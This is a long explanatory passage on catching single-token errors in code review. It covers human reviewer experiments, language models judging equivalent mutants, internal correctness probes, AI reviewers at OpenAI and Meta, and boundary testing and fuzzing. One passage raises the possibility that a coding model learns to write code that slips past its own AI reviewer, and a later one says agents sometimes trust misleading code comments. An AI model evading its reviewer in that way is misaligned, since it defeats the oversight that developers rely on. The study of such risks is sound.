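The explicit instruction has the best evidence, because the 2022 experiment assigned it at random and the effect was large. The instruction probably has to name the right kind of error, so whoever gives it has to know which errors would matter most. A request to look for security problems would do little to help a reviewer check a customer discount, which requires comparing each boundary in the code with the documentation.

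Changing the order of the files takes little effort, but some file always has to come last. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that review tools could show the most problematic files first, or that authors could tell reviewers where to start. Both ideas depend on someone guessing correctly where the errors are. Without such a guess, a reviewer can still give the last file as much time as the first, which the participants in the experiment did not do. Judging by Chromium OS, splitting up large changes should also help, though the evidence on size is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found the lowest rate of later bug fixes in pull requests with about ten files, and higher rates in both very small and very large ones.

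The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection of rare targets improved only when the researchers interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. The bursts also produced more false alarms. In code review, the nearest equivalent would be an occasional batch of changes with planted errors, followed by the answers, and somebody would have to investigate each extra false alarm.

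## Whether AI models notice a single edit that matters

An AI reviewer can catch a wrong decisive token only if it can distinguish edits that change a program's behavior from edits that don't. Researchers test this by making small edits to working programs and asking models whether the behavior changed. GPT-4, from 2023, treated almost every edit as important. Some models from 2025 answer almost perfectly on short programs if they write out their reasoning first, but the edits in that test were also easier to judge.

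### Edits that change nothing

This fragment counts a customer's orders and then works out an average:

```
count = 0
for order in orders:
    count = count + 1
if count > 0:
    average = total / count
```

Changing `>` to `>=` makes the program divide by zero and crash when there are no orders. Changing `>` to `!=` has no effect, because the count starts at zero and only goes up, so it is never negative. A reader needs the first three lines as well as the fourth to know this.

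Programmers call an edited program that behaves exactly like the original an equivalent mutant. These mutants complicate mutation testing, which grades a set of tests by how many mutants it catches, because no test can catch them. No general procedure can identify all of them.

Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, tested 13 models on 4,390 mutants of Java and C programs. They gave some models only an instruction that required a yes-or-no answer. They fine-tuned others (trained them further) on half of the mutants and tested them on the other half. The paper averages its results over harmless and harmful edits, so they don't show how differently the models treated the two. The counts below reproduce its averages for the 1,650 Java mutants in the test half.

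| Model | Harmless edits judged correctly (of 249) | Harmful edits judged correctly (of 1,401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024), instruction only | 81 | 1,217 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), instruction only | 23 | 1,377 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 136 | 1,391 |
| UniXCoder (2022), fine-tuned | 160 | 1,392 |

GPT-4 caught 98% of the harmful edits, but a program that called every edit harmful would have caught them all. GPT-4 called 47 edits harmless and was wrong about 24 of them. Showing it three solved examples first hardly helped. In the C programs, 453 of the 544 test edits were harmless, but it still called nearly all of the edits harmful.

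Fine-tuning helped a great deal, cutting the number of harmful Java edits that GPT-3.5 missed from 184 to 10. UniXCoder, a small model built for code, did best on Java. The scores probably overstate the fine-tuned models' ability, because all the Java mutants came from 19 programs and the researchers split them randomly between training and test sets. The models had therefore almost certainly trained on other mutants of the programs in the test.

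Shu and colleagues also sorted 129 wrong answers by cause, apparently all from the best fine-tuned models rather than GPT-4. In 32 cases the model failed to carry a fact from one statement to the next, like a reader who forgets that `count` is never negative. Another 33 involved comparisons that overlap but are not identical. In a program that keeps aircraft apart, the model called a mutant harmless even though it changed `>=` to `==`, so that a condition that had held for any separation at or above the minimum held only at exactly the minimum. In 19 cases the model failed to identify that two calculations always give the same result, and in 8 it misjudged a comparison that the mutant had reversed.

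The largest group, with 37 cases, concerned rules of the programming language, chiefly the operators `++` and `--`, which add or subtract one. In one C function, a line stores a distance as a whole number, and the mutant puts `--` in front of the variable that the line reads. The model classified this mutant as harmless, but the subtraction happens before the line reads the variable, so the function returns the wrong distance. Putting `--` after the variable would have been harmless, because the subtraction would happen after the read and the function never reads that variable again.

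### Answering at once and reasoning in steps

Theory gives a reason to expect models to have trouble when they must answer immediately. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that transformers can represent highly sensitive functions such as parity, but only with isolated combinations of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the input is long, a tiny change to those parameters tends to produce a much less sensitive function, so training is unlikely to settle on the sensitive one.

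The theory predicts difficulty when very many positions matter and the model cannot safely ignore any of them. It does not imply that a single decisive position is hard. Hahn and Rofin point out that transformers do well at learning a function that reads only the first input bit, although earlier theorems, which limited how much one bit could influence a transformer's output, suggested that this would be difficult. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes the difference in terms of redundancy. The input to a low-sensitivity function contains the same information several times over, while the input to a high-sensitivity function has single tokens that hold information found nowhere else. Program code is often closer to the high-sensitivity case.

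Still, the result applies only loosely to checking programs. Flipping any bit changes the parity of any input, whereas a single edit can change whether a program is correct only if the program is already right or nearly right. Such programs are a tiny share of all possible texts, though they are the ones reviewers usually see.

Intermediate steps make parity easy. Instead of giving the answer at once, a model can go through the bits $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and write down the parity so far:

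$$p_i = p_{i-1} \oplus x_i$$

Here $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and $p_0$ is 0. For the input 1011, the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last bit is the answer. Each step depends on only two bits, however long the input is. A model does something similar when it writes down the possible values of `count` after each line of a program.

In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) measured how much written reasoning helps. They applied one to five kinds of change to short Python programs, with at most one kind altering the behavior, and asked models whether the original and changed versions were equivalent. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-235B (2025) judged 98.3% of pairs correctly when there was one kind of change, but only 79.3% when there were five. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 99.3%. When asked which change had altered the behavior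 in pairs with five kinds, Qwen3 named the right one 18.2% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. Harmless changes can evidently keep a model from noticing a harmful one when it answers without reasoning first.

Some weaker models did badly even with reasoning. GPT-4.1-nano (2025) recognized 99.3% of the pairs whose behavior differed but only 11.6% of the equivalent ones because, like GPT-4, it usually answered "changed". Mistral-Small-24B (2025) judged 94.7% of all pairs correctly but identified the responsible change in only 54.4% of the altered programs. If used as a reviewer, it would often detect an error correctly but point the programmer to the wrong place.

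The near-perfect scores come from an easier task than judging equivalent mutants. The harmful changes were blunt, such as swapping `<` with `>` or `+` with `-`, and the researchers kept only those that made at least one test fail. None turned `>` into `>=`. Some altered every matching operator in the program, not just one. The harmless changes included renaming a variable, adding unused code and rewriting a loop. A model could therefore do well by assuming that a changed operator always matters, an assumption that fails on equivalent mutants.

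Reasoning in steps also gives a model more chances to make a false statement. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models that were recent in November 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of programs in two small languages with unfamiliar rules. Every model gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs. But both programs in every pair behaved alike, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. The verdicts therefore don't measure whether these models notice a harmful edit.

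The models' explanations are more informative than their verdicts. One pair of programs computes a row of pixels in an image. The original resets two variables at the end of each pixel, while the faster version resets them at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent, but it wrongly claimed that the variables also match between pixels. In one run, a variable was 0 in the original and 5 in the faster version at that point. The mismatch is harmless because the faster version resets the variable before using it. If another line had read the variable before that reset, the same false claim would have hidden a real error.

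Wang and colleagues then had the models write their arguments as proofs that software could check. Between 36% and 94% of first attempts were acceptable, depending on the model. With feedback from the checker, the two strongest models exceeded 97%. GPT-6 Luna typically erred by joining two true claims about successive pieces of code when the first did not guarantee what the second needed. This mistake resembles the failure to carry facts between statements in the mutant study, although Luna is a far more capable model.

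The models also judged individual claims of this kind. They accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 claims that a solver, a program that tests logical statements, had found false. That is a good result and the closest these experiments come to measuring whether the newest models notice small errors, although a false claim about a program is different from a wrong token in it.

### Judging one version on its own

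The equivalence tests give the model both versions, which signals that something may have changed. A model reviewing new code has only one version. PrimeVul, a 2024 benchmark, tests this situation by having the model separately judge real functions that contained a vulnerability and their repaired versions. GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing at judging both versions of a function correctly.

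Tests that include buggy programs but not their repaired versions can make a model look better than it is. In *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?*, Mhatre, Nader and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 seven C++ programs with typical beginners' mistakes, and the models found nearly all of them. One mistake was close to a single-token error. A function that should have squared a variable changed only a copy of it, and adding `&` to its parameter would have fixed this. All three models explained the problem. However, every program contained a bug, the prompt asked for a list of errors, and the researchers gave further hints about the harder bugs if the first answer was poor. They did not check whether the models would have accepted the version with the `&`.

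In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to explain a program in plain English, then made one small edit to the program and asked again in a new session. The prompt did not mention errors. A person compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the comparison revealed the edit.

GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) detected 76.5% of the edits to programs with a single function but only 17.3% of the edits to the most complex programs, in which several threads run at once. In a second experiment, with 150 edits to 50 programs written by people, GPT-4 detected 49.3% of the edits and GPT-5.2 (late 2025) detected 85.3%. GPT-5.2 did best when the edit changed a value (92%) and worst when it removed, repeated or moved a statement (76%). It also described the code as faulty for almost half of the edits it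 detected.

When GPT-4 failed, it often described what the code was evidently meant to do instead of what it did. One edit made a function return the last item of a list instead of the smallest, but GPT-4 still wrote, "This method returns the smallest element in the heap". Another edit made a program print the contents of customers' shopping carts instead of their wallet balances but left the printed label "Wallet:" unchanged, and GPT-4 reported that the program printed the balances. A person who trusted the comment above the faulty Firefox line could have made the same kind of mistake.

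In two other failures, the explanation was true but too general to mention the edited detail. A model may leave out a detail that it would have noticed if asked to find errors, so the pass rates probably understate what these models can detect. On the other hand, the programs in the GPT-5.2 comparison were short and mostly had a single function, which made the task easier. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on the complex programs that had given GPT-4 the most trouble.

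The position of the edit, whether near the beginning, middle or end of a program, made no significant difference. Human reviewers, by contrast, found the wrong discount operator less often when its file came last. The programs in the model experiment were short, so its result may not hold for a change that spans many files.

### Signals inside the model

A model might register that a program is wrong without mentioning it. As it reads, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and researchers can look for a pattern in them that distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones. A simple method takes the average hidden state for correct programs, $\bar a_+$, and subtracts the average for incorrect programs, $\bar a_-$. The difference, $v$, is a direction. A new program $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$ gets a score for how far it lies along that direction:

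$$v = \bar a_+ - \bar a_-, \qquad s(x) = \frac{\langle h(x), v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A higher score should mean the program is more likely to be correct. The method does not require running the program or comparing it with another version.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, expected the method to work best with pairs of correct and incorrect programs that differ only in the error, because nothing else could then influence the direction. They made thousands of altered versions of programs using 20 kinds of small edit, kept those that failed the programs' tests, and calculated directions for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

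The directions separated correct programs from new mutants 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use software libraries, and 71.6% of the time on HumanEval, whose tasks are simpler. Guessing would give 50%. So the hidden states of even these small models contain some information about a single wrong edit.

The researchers then used the same directions, calculated from mutants, to choose the one correct program among four independent attempts at a task. On BigCodeBench, accuracy fell to 19.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while directions calculated from ordinary failed attempts reached 56.7%. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, with 47.6% for the directions from mutants and 52.8% for those from ordinary failed attempts. Part of the problem on BigCodeBench was the choice of which network layer to read, because the best layer for mutants was not the best for independent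 attempts. But even with the best choice of layer, the directions from mutants reached only 36.8%.

One possible explanation is that automatic edits often leave odd-looking code. About 31% of the BigCodeBench mutants, for example, were missing a statement. A direction that detects oddness would separate a program from its damaged copy but would be little help with a program that reads normally but solves the wrong problem. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mutants may be unrealistic, though they did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a detector that does well on mutants may still fail on the errors language models make when writing code.

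### One character in the prompt

A decisive token can also be in the prompt. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small random changes to programming tasks and tested whether the code that models wrote still worked and was secure. The models were CodeLlama (70B), DeepSeek-Coder (33B) and Qwen3-Coder (30B). They tried 18 changes to each token in a prompt. Six altered one character, six altered three characters, and six replaced the whole token with a similar one.

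One task was to write a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder included a check that kept the files inside that folder. When a typo changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model left out the check. The typo was in a sentence about what the function should return if an error occurred, which had nothing to do with security.

Random variation between runs explains few of these flips. The researchers ran each original prompt three times at the most predictable setting, and the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. At most positions, only a few of the 18 changes had any effect, and changes in the middle of the prompt did the most damage on average. Some typos made the code safer, but harm was more common, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder was the least affected, but even with the original prompts it produced code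 that was both working and secure for only 56% of the Python tasks and 33% of the C tasks.

These are open models of moderate size, and the researchers could not afford to run the experiment on the largest ones. If a model behaves this way, someone who corrects a typo in a prompt and regenerates the code cannot rely on a review of the earlier version. A diff of the two versions would show what changed, but it could be large, as in the archive example, where the model rewrote much of the function.

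Sternfeld and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it had written any code. They measured how often their predictor would score a random good case above a random bad one; guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.753 for flaws in how a program handles input, which programmers usually fix by adding a check, and 0.674 for flaws that depend on one local choice, such as the name of an encryption method or the value of a setting. The researchers grouped the flaws by hand, apparently after seeing which were easiest to predict, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

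One hypothesis is that a model settles the general shape of a function before it starts writing but chooses individual words only as it reaches them. This has not been tested yet, and the proposed test is to read the model's hidden states while it writes. If the hypothesis is correct, a warning system that uses only the prompt would be least reliable for single-token errors.

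## AI code reviewers in daily use

The models in the single-edit tests judged short programs by reading them, but the AI reviewers that companies now use can also search the rest of a project and run its code. OpenAI's reviewer is part of Codex, its coding agent, and reads every pull request inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues built the reviewer, so they can describe it in detail, but their test of it is not independent.

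### From a suspicion to a comment

Most earlier attempts at AI review gave the model only the diff, sometimes with a few surrounding lines. This is fast, but the diff leaves out the code that depends on the changed lines. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of a cleanup that renames a notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The change compiles and looks tidy, but other programs that listen for the old name would stop receiving the notification, and the diff does not show them.

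Codex gets the whole repository, the diff and the author's description of the change. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the model compares the author's intent with what the diff does, follows the changed code into the files that depend on it, and runs code and tests to check its conclusions. With the Firefox typo, such a reviewer could read the comment about setting bit 0, suspect the `&`, run the expression on a sample address and see that it gives zero. Trębacz and colleagues argue that such checking can take less work than writing the code. The writer has to search for a version that works, while the reviewer needs only a specific idea of what might be wrong and a way to test it.

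OpenAI asked experienced engineers to grade review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the repository and the ability to run code improved recall and precision, and training specifically for code review improved the results further. The grading was difficult. In a talk on *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Trębacz once spent an hour checking a Codex comment that had looked wrong before discovering that it was right.

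A reviewer that can run code may rarely run it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* records what AI reviewers did at each step. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%, and both spent most of their other steps reading and searching. OpenAI has not given a comparable figure for Codex.

The model then has to select which suspected errors to report. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* includes a prompt for teams building their own reviewer. It instructs the model to report only problems that the change introduces and that the author can act on, and to leave out most minor remarks. Each finding has a location, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a priority from 0 to 3, where 0 is the most urgent. The model also labels the whole change "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". On GitHub, Codex posts only findings with priority 0 or 1, according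 to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*.

### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues express the decision as a formula. Written with single letters, the value of a comment is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, and $S$ is the loss that a correct comment would prevent. $V$ is the effort of checking the comment, which somebody spends whether or not it is correct, and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. OpenAI wants the reviewer's findings to maximize this value.

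Here is an example with invented numbers. A reviewer is 60% sure that a `>` should be `>=`. The bug would cost 200 minutes of work later, checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does damage worth another 30 minutes. The value of the comment is

$$0.6 \times 200 - 15 - 0.4 \times 30 = 93 \text{ minutes}$$

so the reviewer should make it. At these costs, a comment is worth making whenever the reviewer is more than about 20% sure. If the bug would cost 100 hours instead, the threshold falls to about 0.7%.

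Under the formula, a reviewer should accept lower precision and report even faint suspicions when a missed error would do enough harm. But a reviewer that reported everything just above a 0.7% threshold would raise more than 100 false alarms for each real error, and people would soon stop reading them. The formula doesn't account for this if every false alarm is given the same weight, because the hundredth probably does more damage than the first.

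Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, however good it is technically. Roughly for this reason, they accepted "modestly reduced recall" in return for higher precision and comments that developers would trust. They don't say how much recall they lost.

When an output has one decisive error, that loss can remove the whole value of the review. A reviewer that is 30% sure an operator is wrong may not report it, and the author then sees the same empty review as for a flawless change. The priority filter can have a similar effect. The wrong boundary in the discount program from the human experiments didn't crash anything, so a model might detect it, give it priority 2 and never post it on GitHub.

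Teams can help an AI reviewer find more errors by writing project-specific rules in a file called `AGENTS.md`. With a rule against renaming `rawResponseItem` notifications, for instance, the model can account for programs that the diff doesn't mention. According to Srikanth, the reviewer in OpenAI's main test of such rules reported 98% of the required findings with the rules and 58.3% without them. OpenAI also tested harmless changes and found that broad instructions easily caused needless comments. Such rules, like the one-sentence security instruction for human reviewers, help only if somebody already knows what kind of error to look for.

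OpenAI uses a different checker when it trains models to write code. Its verdicts help determine which behavior the training rewards, and it can be oversensitive because no developer has to read its false alarms. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both jobs could make it fail at both. For example, a model trained to satisfy the checker might write overcautious or stilted code, which would annoy users. They also distinguish the deployed reviewer from CriticGPT, an earlier OpenAI research model that they considered unsuitable for everyday use.

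### What happens to the comments

Codex comments on 36% of the pull requests that it wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of the comments on people's pull requests. OpenAI does not give the share of people's pull requests that receive comments, so the 36% can't be used to judge whether Codex writes cleaner code than people do. The lower rate of changes could mean that the reviewer is wrong more often about Codex's code, or that people take less care with code they didn't write.

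Other studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, classed 71% of 53,086 comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex as useful. They counted a comment as useful if a person had written that the problem was fixed or had marked the discussion as resolved, which takes one click and requires no change to the code.

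Cynthia and colleagues found replies to only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments. In the discussions they read, the most common explanations for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developers had written the code that way on purpose.

These rates don't cover errors that the reviewer never mentioned. To study those, OpenAI took problems in its own code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex found again with different amounts of computation for reasoning. The model found a large share even with little computation. Its recall was consistently lower on code that Codex had written than on code that people had written, and it fell faster on Codex's code as computation was reduced. True recall is probably lower for both kinds of code, because the test contained no errors that the earlier reviewer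 had missed.

Part of the explanation may be that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. A misunderstanding that leads the model to write `>` instead of `>=` could also lead it to approve the mistake. Trębacz also mentions a more worrying possibility, that the model might learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer. OpenAI can't measure this directly, so it compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in people's code. It considers the reviewer about equally effective on both. This comparison is a weak safeguard because the reviewer would find fewer problems whether the code was cleaner or its errors were better hidden.

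### Errors that people had missed

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, mostly by researchers at Microsoft, tests AI reviewers on real bugs. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and gave that pull request to AI reviewers without telling them it contained a bug. The open-source part of the test has 1,000 bugs from 98 projects. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the other half were found later.

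The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, mentioned 71.9% of these bugs in its five most serious comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that the original reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that came to light later, so an AI reviewer might have caught most of the bugs in this set that had slipped through. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, five months before Opus 5, had found 47.7% of all the bugs.

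The test measures recall but not how many of the other comments were false alarms. Models may also have seen some of the open-source repairs during training. On 800 bugs from one large company's private code, which was certainly not in the training data, performance was up to 25.5% lower. Those bugs more often depended on knowledge from outside the diff, so familiarity with the public projects doesn't explain the whole drop. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the program, much like the human reviewers of Chromium OS.

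A prompt that encouraged the model to explore the project more improved results by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by only 10%. Using several agents together improved results by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading comments in the code had only small and statistically non-significant effects on detection in eight models, although the Microsoft researchers saw individual cases where an agent trusted a misleading comment.

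A flaw in Firefox shows that an AI system can find errors in code that has already passed review. In an advisory of 11 November 2025, Mozilla (2025) described the flaw, numbered CVE-2025-13016 in the public catalog of security flaws, as incorrect boundary conditions in the WebAssembly component. Mozilla rated the impact as high and credited Aisle Research, part of a company that sells AI security analysis. In a second advisory, for the long-term support edition of Firefox, Mozilla (2025) credited Igor Morgenstern, who works at Aisle.

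AISLE's own account, *A High-Severity WebAssembly Boundary Condition Vulnerability in Firefox*, dates the mistake to 7 April 2025 and its discovery to 2 October. Mozilla committed a repair on 15 October. The faulty statement copied the contents of an array. It calculated the length in bytes, but the copying function counted in array elements, so with two-byte elements it copied twice as many as it should have. It also started copying at the header in front of the data instead of at the data itself. The flaw was more than a single wrong token, but it was all in one short statement that looked like ordinary copying code.

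The developers had added a test along with the faulty line. According to AISLE, the test passed because it checked only four characters of the output and mostly took a different path through the program. Human reviewers had also approved the line.

Mozilla's advisories confirm the flaw, its severity and who reported it, but they do not mention AI. The account of AI's role comes from AISLE, which has an interest in telling the story this way. AISLE calls its analyzer autonomous but also writes that Morgenstern "piloted" it, so it is unclear how much a person contributed. One success also doesn't show how many false alarms the analyzer raised or how many flaws it missed. Still, it found a serious error that review and testing had missed in heavily used code.

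AISLE's analyzer read code that was already in Firefox. A reviewer following OpenAI's published prompt would not report a flaw in existing code when reviewing a later pull request, because the prompt limits it to problems the change introduces. An error missed in the review of the change that introduced it therefore needs another check, such as a later reading of the whole program.

### Changes that no person reads

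Meta lets some code changes go live without any human review because of the growing volume of code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the amount of code per change roughly doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta's system, RADAR, sorts changes by who or what wrote them.

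| Author of the change | Main conditions for skipping human review |
|---|---|
| A script that applies a fixed rule | Engineers have approved the script; nobody reviews its individual changes |
| An AI agent or AI-based script | An approved source, a risk score usually among the safest 20% or 50%, and a pass from an AI reviewer |
| A person | An eligible author, no excluded files, a risk score normally among the safest 5%, a pass from an AI reviewer, and a stricter second check |

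The risk score comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident (a failure in a live service). AI agents work from standard instructions for particular tasks, and the 50% limit applies to instructions with a good safety record. To qualify for RADAR, a set of instructions must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. Parts of the company can set their own limits, and one effectively skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer. A person always reviews open-source code and code that falls under financial reporting law.

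The AI reviewer approves a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and everything in the change belongs to a category that Meta considers safe, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of unused code. It sends the change to a person if it finds any sign of a logic error or security problem. One safe category is restructuring that leaves the program's behavior the same, so to classify these changes correctly, the model has to detect any small edit that does alter the behavior. The `&` typo entered Firefox during this kind of restructuring.

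By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the main program. Reviewed changes caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers undid them a third as often. The paper doesn't give the underlying rates, so nobody outside Meta can work out how many incidents there were.

The comparison favors RADAR because the system selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% would then cause the other 40% of incidents, at about one thirteenth the rate of flagged changes. That gap would exist before any human or AI review. RADAR's usual limits are stricter and it applies many other exclusions, so selection could explain much of the difference.

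The way the rate is calculated may also favor RADAR. Adams and colleagues divide by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that RADAR did not merge itself. If some of those never went live, they could not have caused an incident.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. A fairer test would have human reviewers also check a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR, then compare incidents between the two halves. The results so far suggest that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause serious trouble. They don't show that the AI reviewer catches errors as well as a person would, and an incident count leaves out harmful mistakes that don't disrupt a service.

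### Relying on a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. In the talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI was already beginning to see people depend on the reviewer for verification, though the number of problems that got through didn't yet suggest serious harm. OpenAI reports that fewer pull requests now need a later bug fix, but gives no figures.

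In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of respondents often worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. Some developers, however, cannot get authors to take AI comments seriously. One said that authors see an AI review and conclude that "no human reviewed it". Developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume of changes.

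OpenAI advises customers to use Codex in addition to human reviewers, not as a replacement for them. But OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team on which human review of pull requests is optional and AI agents do almost all of the reviewing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI reviewer misses 28% of serious errors and a human reader misses half. If their misses are independent, only 14% of errors get past both. If the person stops reading carefully whenever the AI review is clean, that share rises toward 28%. In practice their misses probably overlap, because both have trouble with errors that depend on distant code, so more than 14% would get past even a careful reader. The human reader adds most by checking what the AI reviewer handles badly, such as whether the change fits an agreement that nobody wrote down in the repository.

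## Running the code: tests, mutants and proofs

Running the code can expose a wrong token that every reader has missed. But it tests only the inputs the checker tries, and it helps only if the checker knows what the output should be.

### Choosing the test that fails

Suppose a shop promises 10% off orders of 100 units or more, and its program contains these lines:

```
if quantity > 100:
    discount = 10
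```

The `>` should be `>=`, the same kind of slip that half of the reviewers missed in the experiment with the membership discount. At a price of 2 per unit, five tests give these totals:

| Units ordered | Correct total | Program's total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 | 198 | 198 |
| 100 | 180 | 200 |
| 101 | 181.80 | 181.80 |
| 150 | 270 | 270 |

Only an order of exactly 100 units reveals the error. The tests with 50 and 150 units already run the program with and without the discount, so coverage (the share of the code that the tests execute) would be 100%.

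In boundary testing, the tester looks up each limit in the requirements and tests it and the values next to it, here 99, 100 and 101. For whole numbers, 99 and 100 together expose any misplaced threshold, and 101 exposes a program that uses `==` and gives the discount only at 100. If the shop sold by weight, a program with a threshold of 99.5 would pass all three tests. The tester also has to know where the limits are, and the requirements may omit some, such as the largest number that fits in a variable.

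The expected total of 180 has to come from the shop's promise. If someone copies the program's output of 200 instead, the test will pass on the wrong program and fail on the correct one. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes tests like this written by language models, which failed on a project's original code and passed on a mutant of it. How often this would happen with real bugs depends on how closely the mutants resemble them.

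### Random inputs, fuzzing and second implementations

If a fault shows on a fraction $p$ of inputs, each random test misses it with probability $1-p$, so the chance that $N$ independent tests reveal it is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A tester who picks order sizes uniformly at random between 1 and 1,000,000 has a one in a million chance of picking 100 on each test. With 10,000 tests, the chance of finding the wrong `>` is about 1%, and reaching 95% would take about 3 million tests. Customers would find it much sooner, because people like round numbers. If one order in 200 is for exactly 100 units, 10,000 real orders would include about 50 wrong bills.

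A fuzzer generates test inputs automatically. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new, and alters them to make more. Suppose a faulty piece of code runs only if the input starts with four particular bytes, which the program checks one after another. A random input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of reaching that code. A fuzzer that keeps each input that gets another byte right, and changes one of the four bytes at random each time, needs about 4,000 attempts on average.

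This guidance does not help find the discount error, because in the faulty program an order of 100 units runs the same lines as an order of 50. A fuzzer on its own also detects mainly crashes and similar failures, so it would likely miss a wrong bill.

A fuzzing run that finds nothing is hard to interpret for the same reason. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that the next input will follow a new path through the program. After 100 hours of one run, the estimate was about 2 in 100 million, so at 1,000 inputs per second a new path would take about 14 hours to appear. The paper treats the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability. The limit does not apply to errors like the wrong `>`, which give a wrong answer on a path the fuzzer has already covered.

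A tester can recognize wrong answers by running a second implementation on the same inputs and comparing the results. Amazon does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes writing the main components twice, as a fast program for use and as a simple model in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The model is about a tenth as long as the program. Every day, a fuzzer spends six hours on each kind of test and usually generates millions of inputs.

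Comparing the two versions exposed 10 bugs. Random tests of general properties, such as whether printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule, exposed another 11. Completely random rules would mostly mention users and attributes that don't exist, so they would test little except the error handling. A generator that built valid rules from the start found bugs faster than coverage guidance, which the team had hoped would lead the fuzzer to more sensible rules. The team now uses both.

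A second implementation gives the right answer for 100 units but does not make that order size more likely to be tested. It also does not reveal the error if both programmers misread the shop's promise in the same way.

### Mutation testing

When every test passes, either the program is right or the tests are too easy. Mutation testing, which counts how many mutants the tests catch, can reveal tests that are too easy. Here is the corrected discount program, with an extra rule that treats a negative order as zero:

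```
if quantity < 0:
    quantity = 0
discount = 0
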